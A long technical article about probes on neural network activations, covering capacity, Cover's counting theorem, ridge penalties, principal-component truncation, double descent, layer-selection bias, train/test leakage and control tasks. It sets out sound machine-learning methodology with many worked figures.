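# Capacity control and overfitting in probes and low-rank readouts of neural network activations

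## What probes are and how their parameters are counted

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from the internal activations of a larger neural network, whose own weights stay fixed. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, that suggests the activations carry information about tense. But a probe often has thousands of weights and sometimes only a few hundred labelled training examples, so it may score well because it has fitted noise or memorised words. Much of the technical literature on probes is about distinguishing these cases from ones where the activations do carry the information.

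Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and recorded how well it predicted the image's class. In ResNet-50, a standard network of this type, the error on held-out images fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 studies of word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, credit two language-processing groups with independently arriving at linear probes of intermediate layers in 2016.

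Interpretability researchers still use probes to find out what a layer's activations contain. Probes have also become a monitoring tool, because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed and so add very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

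### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). Write it h, and write d for its length. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token starts as an embedding vector h₀ and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ does this:

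h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)
hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so hₗ equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers up to ℓ. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most of the probes discussed here take their input from it.

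Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the width of the residual stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no general reason to expect a single coordinate of an activation there to mean anything on its own. This matters for probes restricted to a few coordinates.

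### The basic probes

A linear probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. For a yes/no question the probe answers yes when the score passes a threshold, and a sigmoid function can turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The same formula can predict a quantity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies it to robot-control models to predict what fraction of a task's time remains.

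A language model produces one activation per token, so a probe that classifies a whole prompt needs some way to combine them. The simplest is to average the token scores, which adds no weights. An attention probe instead learns a second vector that decides how much each token counts, so its simplest form has 2d weights. (Kramár and colleagues put a small MLP in front of theirs, which adds many more.)

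With K possible classes, the vector w becomes a matrix W with K rows, one per class:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns the K scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hewitt and Liang used this form to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A K-class probe on d dimensions has Kd weights, plus the K constants in b, which the counts below omit.

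A one-hidden-layer probe puts a bend in the middle:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here W₁ maps the activation to m hidden units, g sets negative values to zero, and W₂ maps the result to the K classes. The probe has m(d + K) weights. With 45 classes and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has 184,320 weights, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units (the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments) has 4,141,000.

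The larger probe can fit curved boundaries that the linear one cannot, but often this helps little. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) reports probes for misconceptions in frozen language models. It scores them by macro-F1, which averages over classes a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The two-layer probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.012 and did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. This doesn't rule out curved structure in the activations, because, as the paper acknowledges, a bigger probe may just overfit more with 565 instances.

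### Human labels or the network's own states

The probes described so far need someone to supply labels, such as a tag for each word or "harmful" or "harmless" for each prompt. Another family of readouts needs no human labels because it takes its targets from the network itself. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) runs text through a model, records each token's activation at an early layer and a later one, and uses linear regression to fit a d × d matrix A so that A times the early activation best approximates the later one. A lens turns an intermediate activation into a distribution over the model's next token. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) train their lenses to match the model's final prediction.

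Probes and lenses differ in their training targets, rather than in the shape of the map. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) describes a "lens" that passes activations through a low-rank map and then through the model's own output weights for digits. It has the form of a lens, but it is trained on human-given labels on an ordered scale, so for the purpose of overfitting it belongs with the probes.

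The distinction affects how much training data is available. Any text provides a new training pair at every token for a readout of the network's own states, whereas labels cost money and are limited in number. But these readouts predict thousands of numbers at once, so they have far more weights to fit.

### Overfitting, held-out scores and capacity

A probe overfits when it fits its training examples more closely than it fits the population they came from. The usual symptom is a large gap between training accuracy, the share of training examples it gets right, and held-out accuracy, the share it gets right among examples kept out of training. The textbook chapter *Generalization* cautions that picking the best of many probes by their test scores risks overfitting the test set as well, so the choice should rest on a separate validation set. It also cautions that held-out accuracy estimates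 future performance only if future data come from the same distribution. A cue peculiar to one dataset will usually be present in its held-out part too, so a probe that relies on the cue can score well there and still fail on other data.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of threshold. AUROC avoids this by measuring the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four positive–negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Adding a constant to every score or doubling them all does not change their order, so for a linear probe on single activations, AUROC depends only on the direction of w.

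Capacity is how many different labellings or functions a probe can fit. If a type of probe can fit any labels, even random ones, then a perfect training score is no evidence of a pattern. This is a realistic concern because activations can have more dimensions than there are training examples. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe trained on 2,625 examples of 5,376-dimensional activations.

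More parameters often mean more capacity, but not always. *Generalization* cites kernel methods, which work in spaces with infinitely many parameters and limit their complexity in other ways. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett showed that for networks of sigmoid units with small weights and a small training error, performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. His theorem is about those networks rather than linear probes, but its lesson also applies to probes.

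### Four different limits

People describe a probe as "small" or "constrained" in at least four senses.

| Limit | What it restricts | How to impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | How many numbers training can adjust | A smaller input, fewer hidden units, or factored matrices |
| Rank | How many independent directions the weight matrix reads | Factor W into two thin matrices |
| Weight size | How large the weights can grow | Ridge penalty: add a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss |
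| Coordinates used | How many entries of the activation have non-zero weight | Select a few neurons or dictionary features |

Rank is the one with the most arithmetic. To hold a K × d matrix to rank r, write it as W = LR, where R has r rows of length d and L has K rows of length r. R reduces the activation to r numbers, and L computes all K scores from those. The factored probe has r(K + d) weights. For 45 classes, 4,096 dimensions and rank 10, that makes 41,410, against 184,320 for the full matrix. (Strictly, r² of these are redundant, since one can mix the r intermediate numbers in L and unmix them in R without changing the product.)

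Low-rank factoring reduces the parameter count much more for maps between activations. A dense map between two 4,096-dimensional states has 4,096² (about 16.8 million) weights. A rank-64 map stored as two factors has 2 × 64 × 4,096 (about 524,000), roughly 3% as many.

Parameter count and rank do not determine each other. The factored probe with rank 10 has exactly as many weights as a one-hidden-layer probe with 10 hidden units, but only the one with hidden units can compute non-linear functions. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried rank-384 factors on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The two factors together have as many weights as the dense 768 × 768 matrix, but their product can have at most half the rank.

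In many lenses, the low-rank matrix is an update added to the identity map, which passes the activation through unchanged. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) notes that the resulting matrix is generally full rank, so such a lens can still use every direction of the activation.

A ridge penalty discourages steep changes in a probe's score by penalizing large weights. It keeps every parameter and still allows the weight vector w to point in any direction. The scores of two activations can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the activations, so a probe with small weights cannot give very different scores to nearly identical activations. How small the weights must be depends on the scale of the activations, since doubling every activation and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged.

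Limiting the number of coordinates a probe uses can restrict it less than its weight count suggests. A probe that uses 10 of 4,096 coordinates has only 10 weights, but there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose those coordinates, and searching through them for the best fit can itself cause overfitting. The number of non-zero weights also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream can turn a probe with 10 non-zero weights into one with thousands, though it doesn't change the rank of W or the length of w.

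### The yes/no probe

Most monitoring probes make a single yes/no classification, and a rank limit has no effect on them. Their weights form a matrix with one row, so its rank is already 1. The only lower rank is 0, which gives a probe whose output doesn't depend on the activation. Factoring the matrix adds a parameter, since the formula with K = 1 and r = 1 gives d + 1 weights instead of d. More generally, Hewitt and Liang note in a footnote that a linear probe's rank can't exceed its number of outputs.

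Giving the probe two outputs, one for yes and one for no, doesn't change this. Softmax over two scores depends only on their difference, so the outputs' weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, affect the prediction only through w₁ − w₂. For any vector w, setting w₁ = w/2 and w₂ = −w/2 gives w₁ − w₂ = w with a weight matrix of rank 1.

So the limit has to come from something else, such as a ridge penalty or a cap on the number of non-zero weights, both of which work on a single vector just as they do on a matrix. The remaining option is to restrict the probe's input to a smaller space. A matrix P reduces the activation h from d numbers to m, and the probe is trained on Ph instead of h. If P keeps the first 50 principal components (the 50 orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most), the probe has 50 weights instead of 4,096.

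This works only if P is not trained on the same labels along with the probe. If P is trained together with a single yes/no probe, the restriction vanishes, because training can point P in any direction and the combination can again produce any w. Principal components avoid the problem because computing them takes no labels, and a projection shared by many probes is constrained by all the other tasks. In 2016, Alain and Bengio used a cruder fix for Inception v3, another image network. Some of its early layers have millions of features, so they fitted their probes to a fixed random subset. They doubted that a learned projection would help, since the projection matrix could take even more storage than the probe.

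Any fixed restriction on a probe can also exclude the relevant signal. The directions in which activations vary most may not carry the property, so a probe limited to the top 50 principal components can miss a signal that a ridge-penalised probe on all 4,096 dimensions would find.

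## How a linear probe overfits, and what regularisation does

A linear probe divides activations with a flat boundary and assigns one label to each side. Unless the activations have a special arrangement, such as three on one line, the number of labellings such boundaries can produce depends only on the number of activations and their dimension. Thomas Cover published a formula for this number in a 1965 article on pattern recognition. It shows that a probe with few enough examples relative to the dimension can fit any labelling, including a random one.

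### Counting the labellings a probe can fit

A set of N activations has 2ᴺ possible yes/no labellings. A labelling is linearly separable if some w and b give every yes a positive score and every no a negative one. Cover's theorem assumes that the points are in general position: no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points in a flat space of d − 1 dimensions. The number of separable labellings is then

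2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the existing points. If one of its separating boundaries can pass exactly through the new point, then a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that double equals the count for one dimension fewer. Applying this rule repeatedly produces the sum. (Orhan's version has no constant b, so its sum stops one term earlier. A constant acts like an extra coordinate that always equals 1.)

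In a plane, d is 2. For three points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 14 of 16. If those points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. For six points, it gives 32 of 64. In any dimension d, a linear probe can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

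In high dimensions the change around that halfway mark is abrupt. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that nearly all random labellings are separable when there are somewhat fewer than two points per adjustable weight, and almost none are when there are somewhat more. He proposed two points per weight as the natural capacity of such a classifier. The same count applies to curved boundaries, as long as the score is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. A probe that also reads the squares and pairwise products of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million weights, so it could fit random labels on about 16 million examples.

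With 300 prompts and activations of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit every one of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) labellings, because 300 is far below 4,097. If a researcher labels the prompts by tossing a coin, the probe will still reach 100% accuracy on the training prompts, but only about 50% on new ones. Even with 8,194 prompts, it would have a 50% chance of fitting a random labelling perfectly. The probe mentioned earlier, with 2,625 examples and 5,376 dimensions, can also fit any labelling of its examples.

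Held-out accuracy is informative even when training accuracy is not, and one can check it with the same coin-toss idea. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. A probe trained this way should score at chance on the test set, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the split or the scoring.

Adding one new prompt to the 300 makes 301, still below 4,097, so by the same theorem the probe could fit the old labels together with either label for the new one. Cover called such a point ambiguous. Every new prompt in general position is ambiguous here, so the probe's answer depends on the rule that picks one boundary out of the many that fit the 300 labels. Cover pointed out that his calculation left out two things that help in practice: real categories tend to form clusters, and training procedures tend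 to put the boundary midway between them.

### Why the logistic loss needs a penalty

Most linear probes choose their boundary by logistic regression. Write y = +1 for yes and y = −1 for no. The loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−y·s))

where s is the probe's score. The loss is small when the score is large and has the right sign. Suppose that some w and b separate the training examples, so that y·s is positive for all of them. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary where it was but doubles every score, and so lowers every loss. For an example with y·s = 1, the loss is 0.313. Doubling brings it to 0.127, and multiplying by ten brings it to 0.00005. The loss gets as close to zero as one likes without reaching it, so no finite set of weights is best.

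Labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable, and without a penalty a probe's weights grow until the software stops. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to penalise such probes. The result of an unpenalised fit depends partly on the stopping rule, and a weak penalty can leave this problem in place if the software stops early. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that three of four lightly penalised probes in a draft had reached the limit on training steps, and that their results varied with the number of processor threads.

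A ridge penalty changes the quantity to be minimised to

average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights and λ sets the strength. Growing weights can now save at most the loss that remains, while the penalty increases with the square of their length. Beyond some length the cost exceeds the saving, so a finite minimum exists. (The constant b usually goes unpenalised, so the training data must contain both classes.)

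In a one-dimensional example with one yes at +1 and one no at −1, b is 0 by symmetry and the best weight w solves λw = 1/(1 + eʷ). The weight is about 1.6 when λ = 0.1 and about 5.2 when λ = 0.001, so a penalty a hundred times weaker makes the weight only about three times as large.

AUROC depends only on the direction of w, so a ridge penalty can improve it only by changing that direction. When λ is very large, w points along the difference between the average yes and no activations. When λ approaches zero on separable data, w approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary. Intermediate values of λ give a direction that uses more of the detail in the data than the difference of means does, and depends less on individual examples than the widest-gap direction does.

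The penalty treats all coordinates alike, so their scale matters. A coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so the penalty barely constrains it. Researchers therefore often standardise activations first by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training examples only.

### What tuning the penalty gains

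Gao and colleagues tested how much the choice of λ matters. They trained probes on every layer of six language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets consisted of yes/no questions about text, such as whether a headline is sarcastic or a post is hateful. For each model, layer and dataset, their method (RAPTOR) selected the λ with the best validation accuracy, then retrained the probe on the training and validation examples together.

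Tuning the penalty instead of fixing it raised test accuracy by 3.52 percentage points averaged over all layers, and by 3.08 points at the best layer, which was also chosen on validation data. The gain varied by dataset. On the hate-speech dataset, the layer average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. On a dataset of statements about cities, the same model's best-layer accuracy was already 99.8% with the fixed penalty and fell to 99.5% with tuning.

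The fixed baseline was itself a ridge probe, with λ equal to one divided by the number of training examples. This is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, where it appears as C = 1 (C is the inverse of the penalty strength). The three points therefore measure the gain from tuning the penalty rather than from having one. A new type of probe may start with an advantage of about three points if its inventors tune it but leave the linear baseline at the default. With a tuned penalty, the linear probe roughly matched xRFM, a much slower non-linear method, scoring 86.64% against xRFM's 86.37% at the best layer and 81.85% against 81.88% averaged over layers.

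Researchers also use w to steer models, adding it to the activations to push the output towards a concept. For this purpose, w should not depend much on which examples happened to be in the training set. Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the fixed penalty. Any two runs share about four fifths of their examples, so probes trained on entirely separate samples would have less similar directions.

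To explain the link between penalty and stability, the paper splits the learned w into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part comes from noise in the sample. If two probes have independent noise, the cosine between them is about

α² / (α² + σ²)

so a penalty that suppresses σ more than α makes probes agree more. Stability alone is a poor goal, though. The plain difference of means was more stable than RAPTOR on average across layers, yet its accuracy was 7.15 points lower averaged over layers and 3.96 points lower at the best layer.

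*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a different method to measure the noise that probes absorb. It trains probes on pairs of models with the same examples and measures how strongly the probes' errors correlate. Training the two probes on separate halves of the examples lowered the correlation by 0.043 for logistic probes and left it almost unchanged for difference-of-means probes. So logistic probes on different models had partly been fitting the same chance patterns in the shared examples. The effect is modest, and some of it may come from the smaller training sets, so the paper treats 0.043 as an upper bound on the contribution of shared noise.

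### Keeping only the top principal components

Another way to regularise is to train the probe on only the first m principal components of the activations. If m is 50, then by Cover's count the probe can fit every labelling of 51 prompts and half the labellings of 102, but fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the labellings of 300.

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this on image networks. They took 5,000 photographs in ten categories from the CIFAR-10 dataset, replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, and trained linear probes on the last-layer features of three frozen networks. They scored the probes on correctly labelled test images.

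The largest effect was on EfficientNet-B0, whose features have 1,280 dimensions. The probe scored 88.8% with correct labels, but only 49.0% when 40% of the labels were wrong. Keeping about 60 components brought it back to 85.0%. Wang and Zhang chose that number using test accuracy, but choosing it on 1,000 correctly labelled validation images still gave 84.1%.

5,000 examples are too many for a linear yes/no probe on 1,280 dimensions to fit random labels perfectly, according to Cover's count, which gives 2,562 examples as the point where half of all possible labellings can be fitted perfectly. The probe still overfitted badly, because a probe can fit much of the noise without being able to fit all of it. On ResNet-18, with 512 dimensions and 40% wrong labels, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 21.7 points with all dimensions and by 4.1 points with 40 components.

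The top principal components work well here partly because there are fewer of them. Wang and Zhang also projected the features onto random directions, which reduces the number of dimensions without regard to variance. For EfficientNet at 40% noise, this gained 27.0 points, compared with 36.0 for principal components. Across all the noisy settings, random projection gave roughly 40 to 75% of the gain from principal components. The rest of the gain comes from the top components capturing most of the differences between categories. In EfficientNet's features, the first 40 components held 98.7% of the separation between category averages, even though the first 60 held only 58.6% of the total variance. Dropping the other dimensions therefore removed little of that separation, and the probe had mostly used them to fit wrong labels.

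With correct labels, truncation did not help in any of the three networks. It also helped less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The full feature space was still best there with 20% of labels wrong, and truncation gained 1.7 points with 40% wrong and 4.3 points with 60% wrong.

The probe that fell to 49.0% used scikit-learn's default ridge penalty. When Wang and Zhang tuned the penalty on the clean validation images and kept all dimensions, the probe beat the principal-component probe in all six noisy settings, even when they tuned the latter's penalty too. The margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 points. For EfficientNet at 40% noise, the full-dimensional probe scored 85.9% and the principal-component probe 85.3%. Wang and Zhang therefore recommend using truncation to diagnose where a probe overfits and ridge tuning to correct it.

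A formula from linear regression suggests why ridge has the edge. Along a component with variance v, a ridge penalty of strength λ multiplies the fitted weight by

v / (v + λ)

With λ = 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. Truncation multiplies by 1 up to the cut-off and by 0 after it. Ridge therefore suppresses the same low-variance directions, but it leaves some room for a strong signal in one of them. (Standardising the coordinates first changes the variances and so the amounts of shrinkage.)

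Wang and Zhang's evidence comes only from image networks with randomly corrupted labels, and their tuning relied on clean validation labels. But Kirin found a small benefit on a language model with naturally noisy labels, which were people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. With 32,000 training pairs, a linear probe on 512 components picked the preferred reply 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a probe on all 2,048 dimensions.

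### Double descent

As a linear probe without a penalty gets more dimensions to work with, its error on new data can rise to a sharp peak and then fall again, rather than rising steadily as the probe overfits. This pattern is called double descent. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) works it out exactly for an idealised probe that predicts a quantity by linear regression.

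Their model computes principal components from a large set of unlabelled inputs, keeps the top m, and fits a regression on n labelled examples. If several sets of weights fit equally well, it uses the one with the smallest norm. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with one direction of extra variance, and the formulas hold in the limit where all the sizes grow in proportion.

The error in the learned weights has three parts. Some of the true signal is missing, because the probe dropped it or had too few examples to recover it. Some of the dropped signal leaks back in and distorts the weights on the retained dimensions. The third part is the variance, which comes from fitting noise. With γ = m/n, it equals

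[min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|] × noise

where "noise" includes both errors in the labels and the effects of dropped signal that look like errors. The factor in front has no upper bound near γ = 1, where the number of retained dimensions equals the number of labelled examples. For 300 labelled examples it takes these values:

| Dimensions kept | γ | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 1 |
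| 270 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 330 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 600 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 13.7 | 0.08 |

Below the peak, the probe cannot fit the training data exactly, so it leaves much of the noise unfitted. At the peak, where m = n, exactly one set of weights fits every example. Those weights must reproduce all the noise, and they have to be very large to do so because some directions vary very little in the sample. Past the peak, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the smallest of them can be quite small. Training error is zero from the peak onwards, so it cannot show how badly the probe overfits.

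The variance in the last row is low mainly because the fitted weights are close to zero, so it does not mean the probe is good. If the inputs have no dominant direction, 300 examples in 4,096 dimensions reveal only 300/4,096, or about 7%, of the squared length of the true weights. A probe with that many dimensions does well only if the activations have strong structure and the property lines up with that structure.

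A ridge penalty removes the cause of the double-descent peak. Unpenalised regression divides by the singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much the sample varies in each direction, and near m = n some of these are close to zero. Ridge replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which cannot exceed 1/(2√λ). Tuning the penalty therefore prevents the worst of double descent. The risk is mainly to probes with little or no penalty and about as many dimensions as examples.

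According to the theory, how many components to keep depends on the amount of unlabelled and labelled data. When both are scarce, the estimated components are unreliable and one should keep nearly all of them. When unlabelled data is abundant but labels are few, it is better to keep only a small number. When labels are plentiful, there is little need to compress. Stronger compression is also better when the labels are noisier or the property lies along the dominant directions of variance.

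Njaradi and colleagues checked these predictions with probes on Pythia, a family of small language models with public snapshots from throughout training. They treated later snapshots as having seen more unlabelled data. On a sentiment task with 2,000 labelled sentences, later snapshots benefited from stronger compression, but this advantage disappeared with more labels. Corrupting the training labels lowered the best number of components across nine language-understanding datasets, which agrees with Wang and Zhang's results on images.

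With only about 100 labelled sentences, however, the best number of components, m, was high again, contrary to the simple rule that few labels call for heavy compression. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to a weak alignment between sentiment and the dominant directions, which the theory allows for. But a researcher with 100 labels usually can't know that alignment in advance, and so still needs validation data to choose m. Njaradi and colleagues also report that tuning m always matched or beat using the full space. That result is nearly guaranteed if the same validation data is used to choose m and to score it, because the full space is one of the options.

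### Choosing layers and settings

Making a choice based on test scores is a form of fitting, even though it adds no weights. Suppose probes on 12 layers each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would be about 6.5 points too high on average. In practice, probes on different layers of one network tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so the excess is usually smaller.

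The inflation from choosing a layer by its test score varies a lot between fields. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Picking the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether an inner layer beat the output layer. The gap overstates the inflation, because it cannot be negative by construction and it also includes cases where validation picked a poor layer because the validation and test subjects were different people. One of the datasets had only four test subjects.

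In language models the effect looks much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared 12 layers per model and found that average inflation per task ranged from 0.001 to 0.019. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers give similar results, with the top three candidates in each tested model less than 0.015 apart on its correlation measure. Even so, the chosen layer did worse on test data than on validation data in 9 of 12 models, and the largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236.

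Nested cross-validation avoids the problem without giving up much data. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a clear example. The question was whether a language model's activations at the end of a programming problem predict if the code it is about to write will pass the tests. There were 444 problems and 2,560 dimensions, so a probe could have fitted any labelling. The procedure went as follows:

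1. Set aside 20% of the problems at random as a test set.
2. Split the rest into five parts. For each of 8 layers and 5 penalty strengths, train on four parts and score on the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Retrain with the best of the 40 combinations on all the non-test problems, and score once on the test set.
4. Repeat with 50 different random test sets and average.

Di Cicco also fitted the standardisation and the principal components (enough to keep 95% of the variance) on the training problems only. The average AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a probe given only prompt length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension, the AUROC was still 0.842. The quoted margin of ±0.008 is probably too narrow, because the 50 test sets come from the same 444 problems and overlap heavily.

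Di Cicco most often selected the strongest penalty in the search range, a thousand times stronger than scikit-learn's default. Kirin's small non-linear probes also ended up with the strongest penalty available in the main comparison. When the best penalty is the strongest one tried, an even stronger one might do better, so the range should be wider. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) searches eight strengths from 0.0001 to 1,000, again with nested cross-validation.

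The amount of tuning also matters when comparing two sets of activations. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined a claim that extra training on unlabelled brain recordings improves seizure detection by up to 36.2 points. Most of that gain came from how the released code loaded and read the networks. After they corrected those problems, two comparisons with a fixed probe recipe still showed gains near 21 points. These gains shrank when both sets of activations got the same search over 30 probe settings, because the fixed recipe had suited one set better than the other.

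Selecting a checkpoint by test accuracy can even favour one that benefits from an error in the evaluation. The first version of Kirin's paper reported the second of five training checkpoints, which had the highest test accuracy, 95.2%. That evaluation always showed the preferred reply first, and this checkpoint had the strongest bias towards the first reply. When the replies were scored in both orders, its accuracy was 64.7%, and it was no longer the most accurate checkpoint.

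### Near-duplicates across the split

Held-out accuracy detects memorisation only if the held-out examples differ enough from the training examples. A probe that has memorised a training example can also score well on a held-out example that is nearly a copy of it.

Kirin's first version is another example of this. Its linear probe classified the difference between the activations for a preferred reply and a rejected one. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data, the difference labelled +1 and its negative labelled −1. A random split put the two rows of many pairs on opposite sides. Because the probe had no constant term, fitting one row correctly guaranteed the right answer on the other. The probe scored 84.5%, and 61.5% in the corrected version, which keeps both rows of a pair on the same side of the split.

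The same mistake can push accuracy below chance. Another probe in that first version classified each reply separately, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies in a pair belong to the same conversation, so their activations are similar, but their labels are opposite. The probe therefore tended to give a test reply its partner's label, and it was right only 21.75% of the time. With a proper split it scored 54.9%, so the low score was a result of the faulty split. The first version had cited that score as evidence that the model encodes preference only as a comparison between replies.

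*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found the same effect with pairs of questions whose contexts either agree or conflict with a model's knowledge. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 when each pair stayed together. The best layer reached about 0.88. So leakage of this kind also makes validation scores unreliable for choosing a layer.

Duplicates can arise without deliberate pairing. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), short or formulaic answers produced identical or almost identical activations after averaging over tokens. The fix was to keep each group of duplicates on one side of the split. Examples can also be related through their subject. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers to questions about scientists. With Llama, a small neural-network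 probe scored 0.904 when questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed together. The score fell by 0.186 with Mistral and 0.150 with Qwen. A second method's scores fell by only 0.009 to 0.026. This fits the idea that probes with more capacity gain more from leakage, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

Having related examples in both the training and test sets doesn't always inflate a probe's test score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors inserted into worked solutions, with many variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same set changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Detection was almost perfect either way, so leakage could hardly have raised the score.

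It is hard to predict how much a leak will matter, so it is safer to rule it out. Kirin recommends splitting the data by whatever unit generated the rows (a pair, a person, a problem) and checking that the number of units appearing on both sides is zero. The same grouping has to apply to every inner split used to choose a layer or a penalty. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when choosing one of 32 layers, using cross-validation on only the training data and keeping pairs together.

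## Control tasks as a test for memorisation by the probe

Held-out data can reveal that a probe has fitted noise, because noise does not repeat on new examples, but not that it has learned the task itself from the labels. Suppose a probe tags words with their parts of speech. If the activations make it easy to tell which word the model is processing, the probe can learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. New sentences contain mostly the same words, so the probe will tag them well even if the network never grouped words into nouns and determiners. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on his work with Liang, Hewitt compares the network to a camera, which nobody would say has learned to classify images just because one can train a classifier on its photographs.

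These two failures are easy to confuse. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 591 probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly, of which 426 scored below 10% on test data. The low test scores are enough to show that those 426 probes did not generalise, but the paper presents this as the kind of gap that control tasks exist to detect. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for probes whose test scores are high.

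### Building a control task

A word type is a word in the abstract, such as "run", and a word token is one occurrence of it. Hewitt and Liang build their control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Give each type one of the 45 tags at random, independently of the other types. The random draw follows the frequencies of the real tags, so that the control task has a similar mix of labels.
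3. Label every token with its type's random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

The control task might tag "run" as an adverb in both "they run" and "a long run", although it is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. The network cannot have learned these tags, because they are random and have nothing to do with language. The probe has to identify the word from the activation and recall its tag, which it must memorise separately for each word because no rule predicts the tags. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data, so the best possible score is the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

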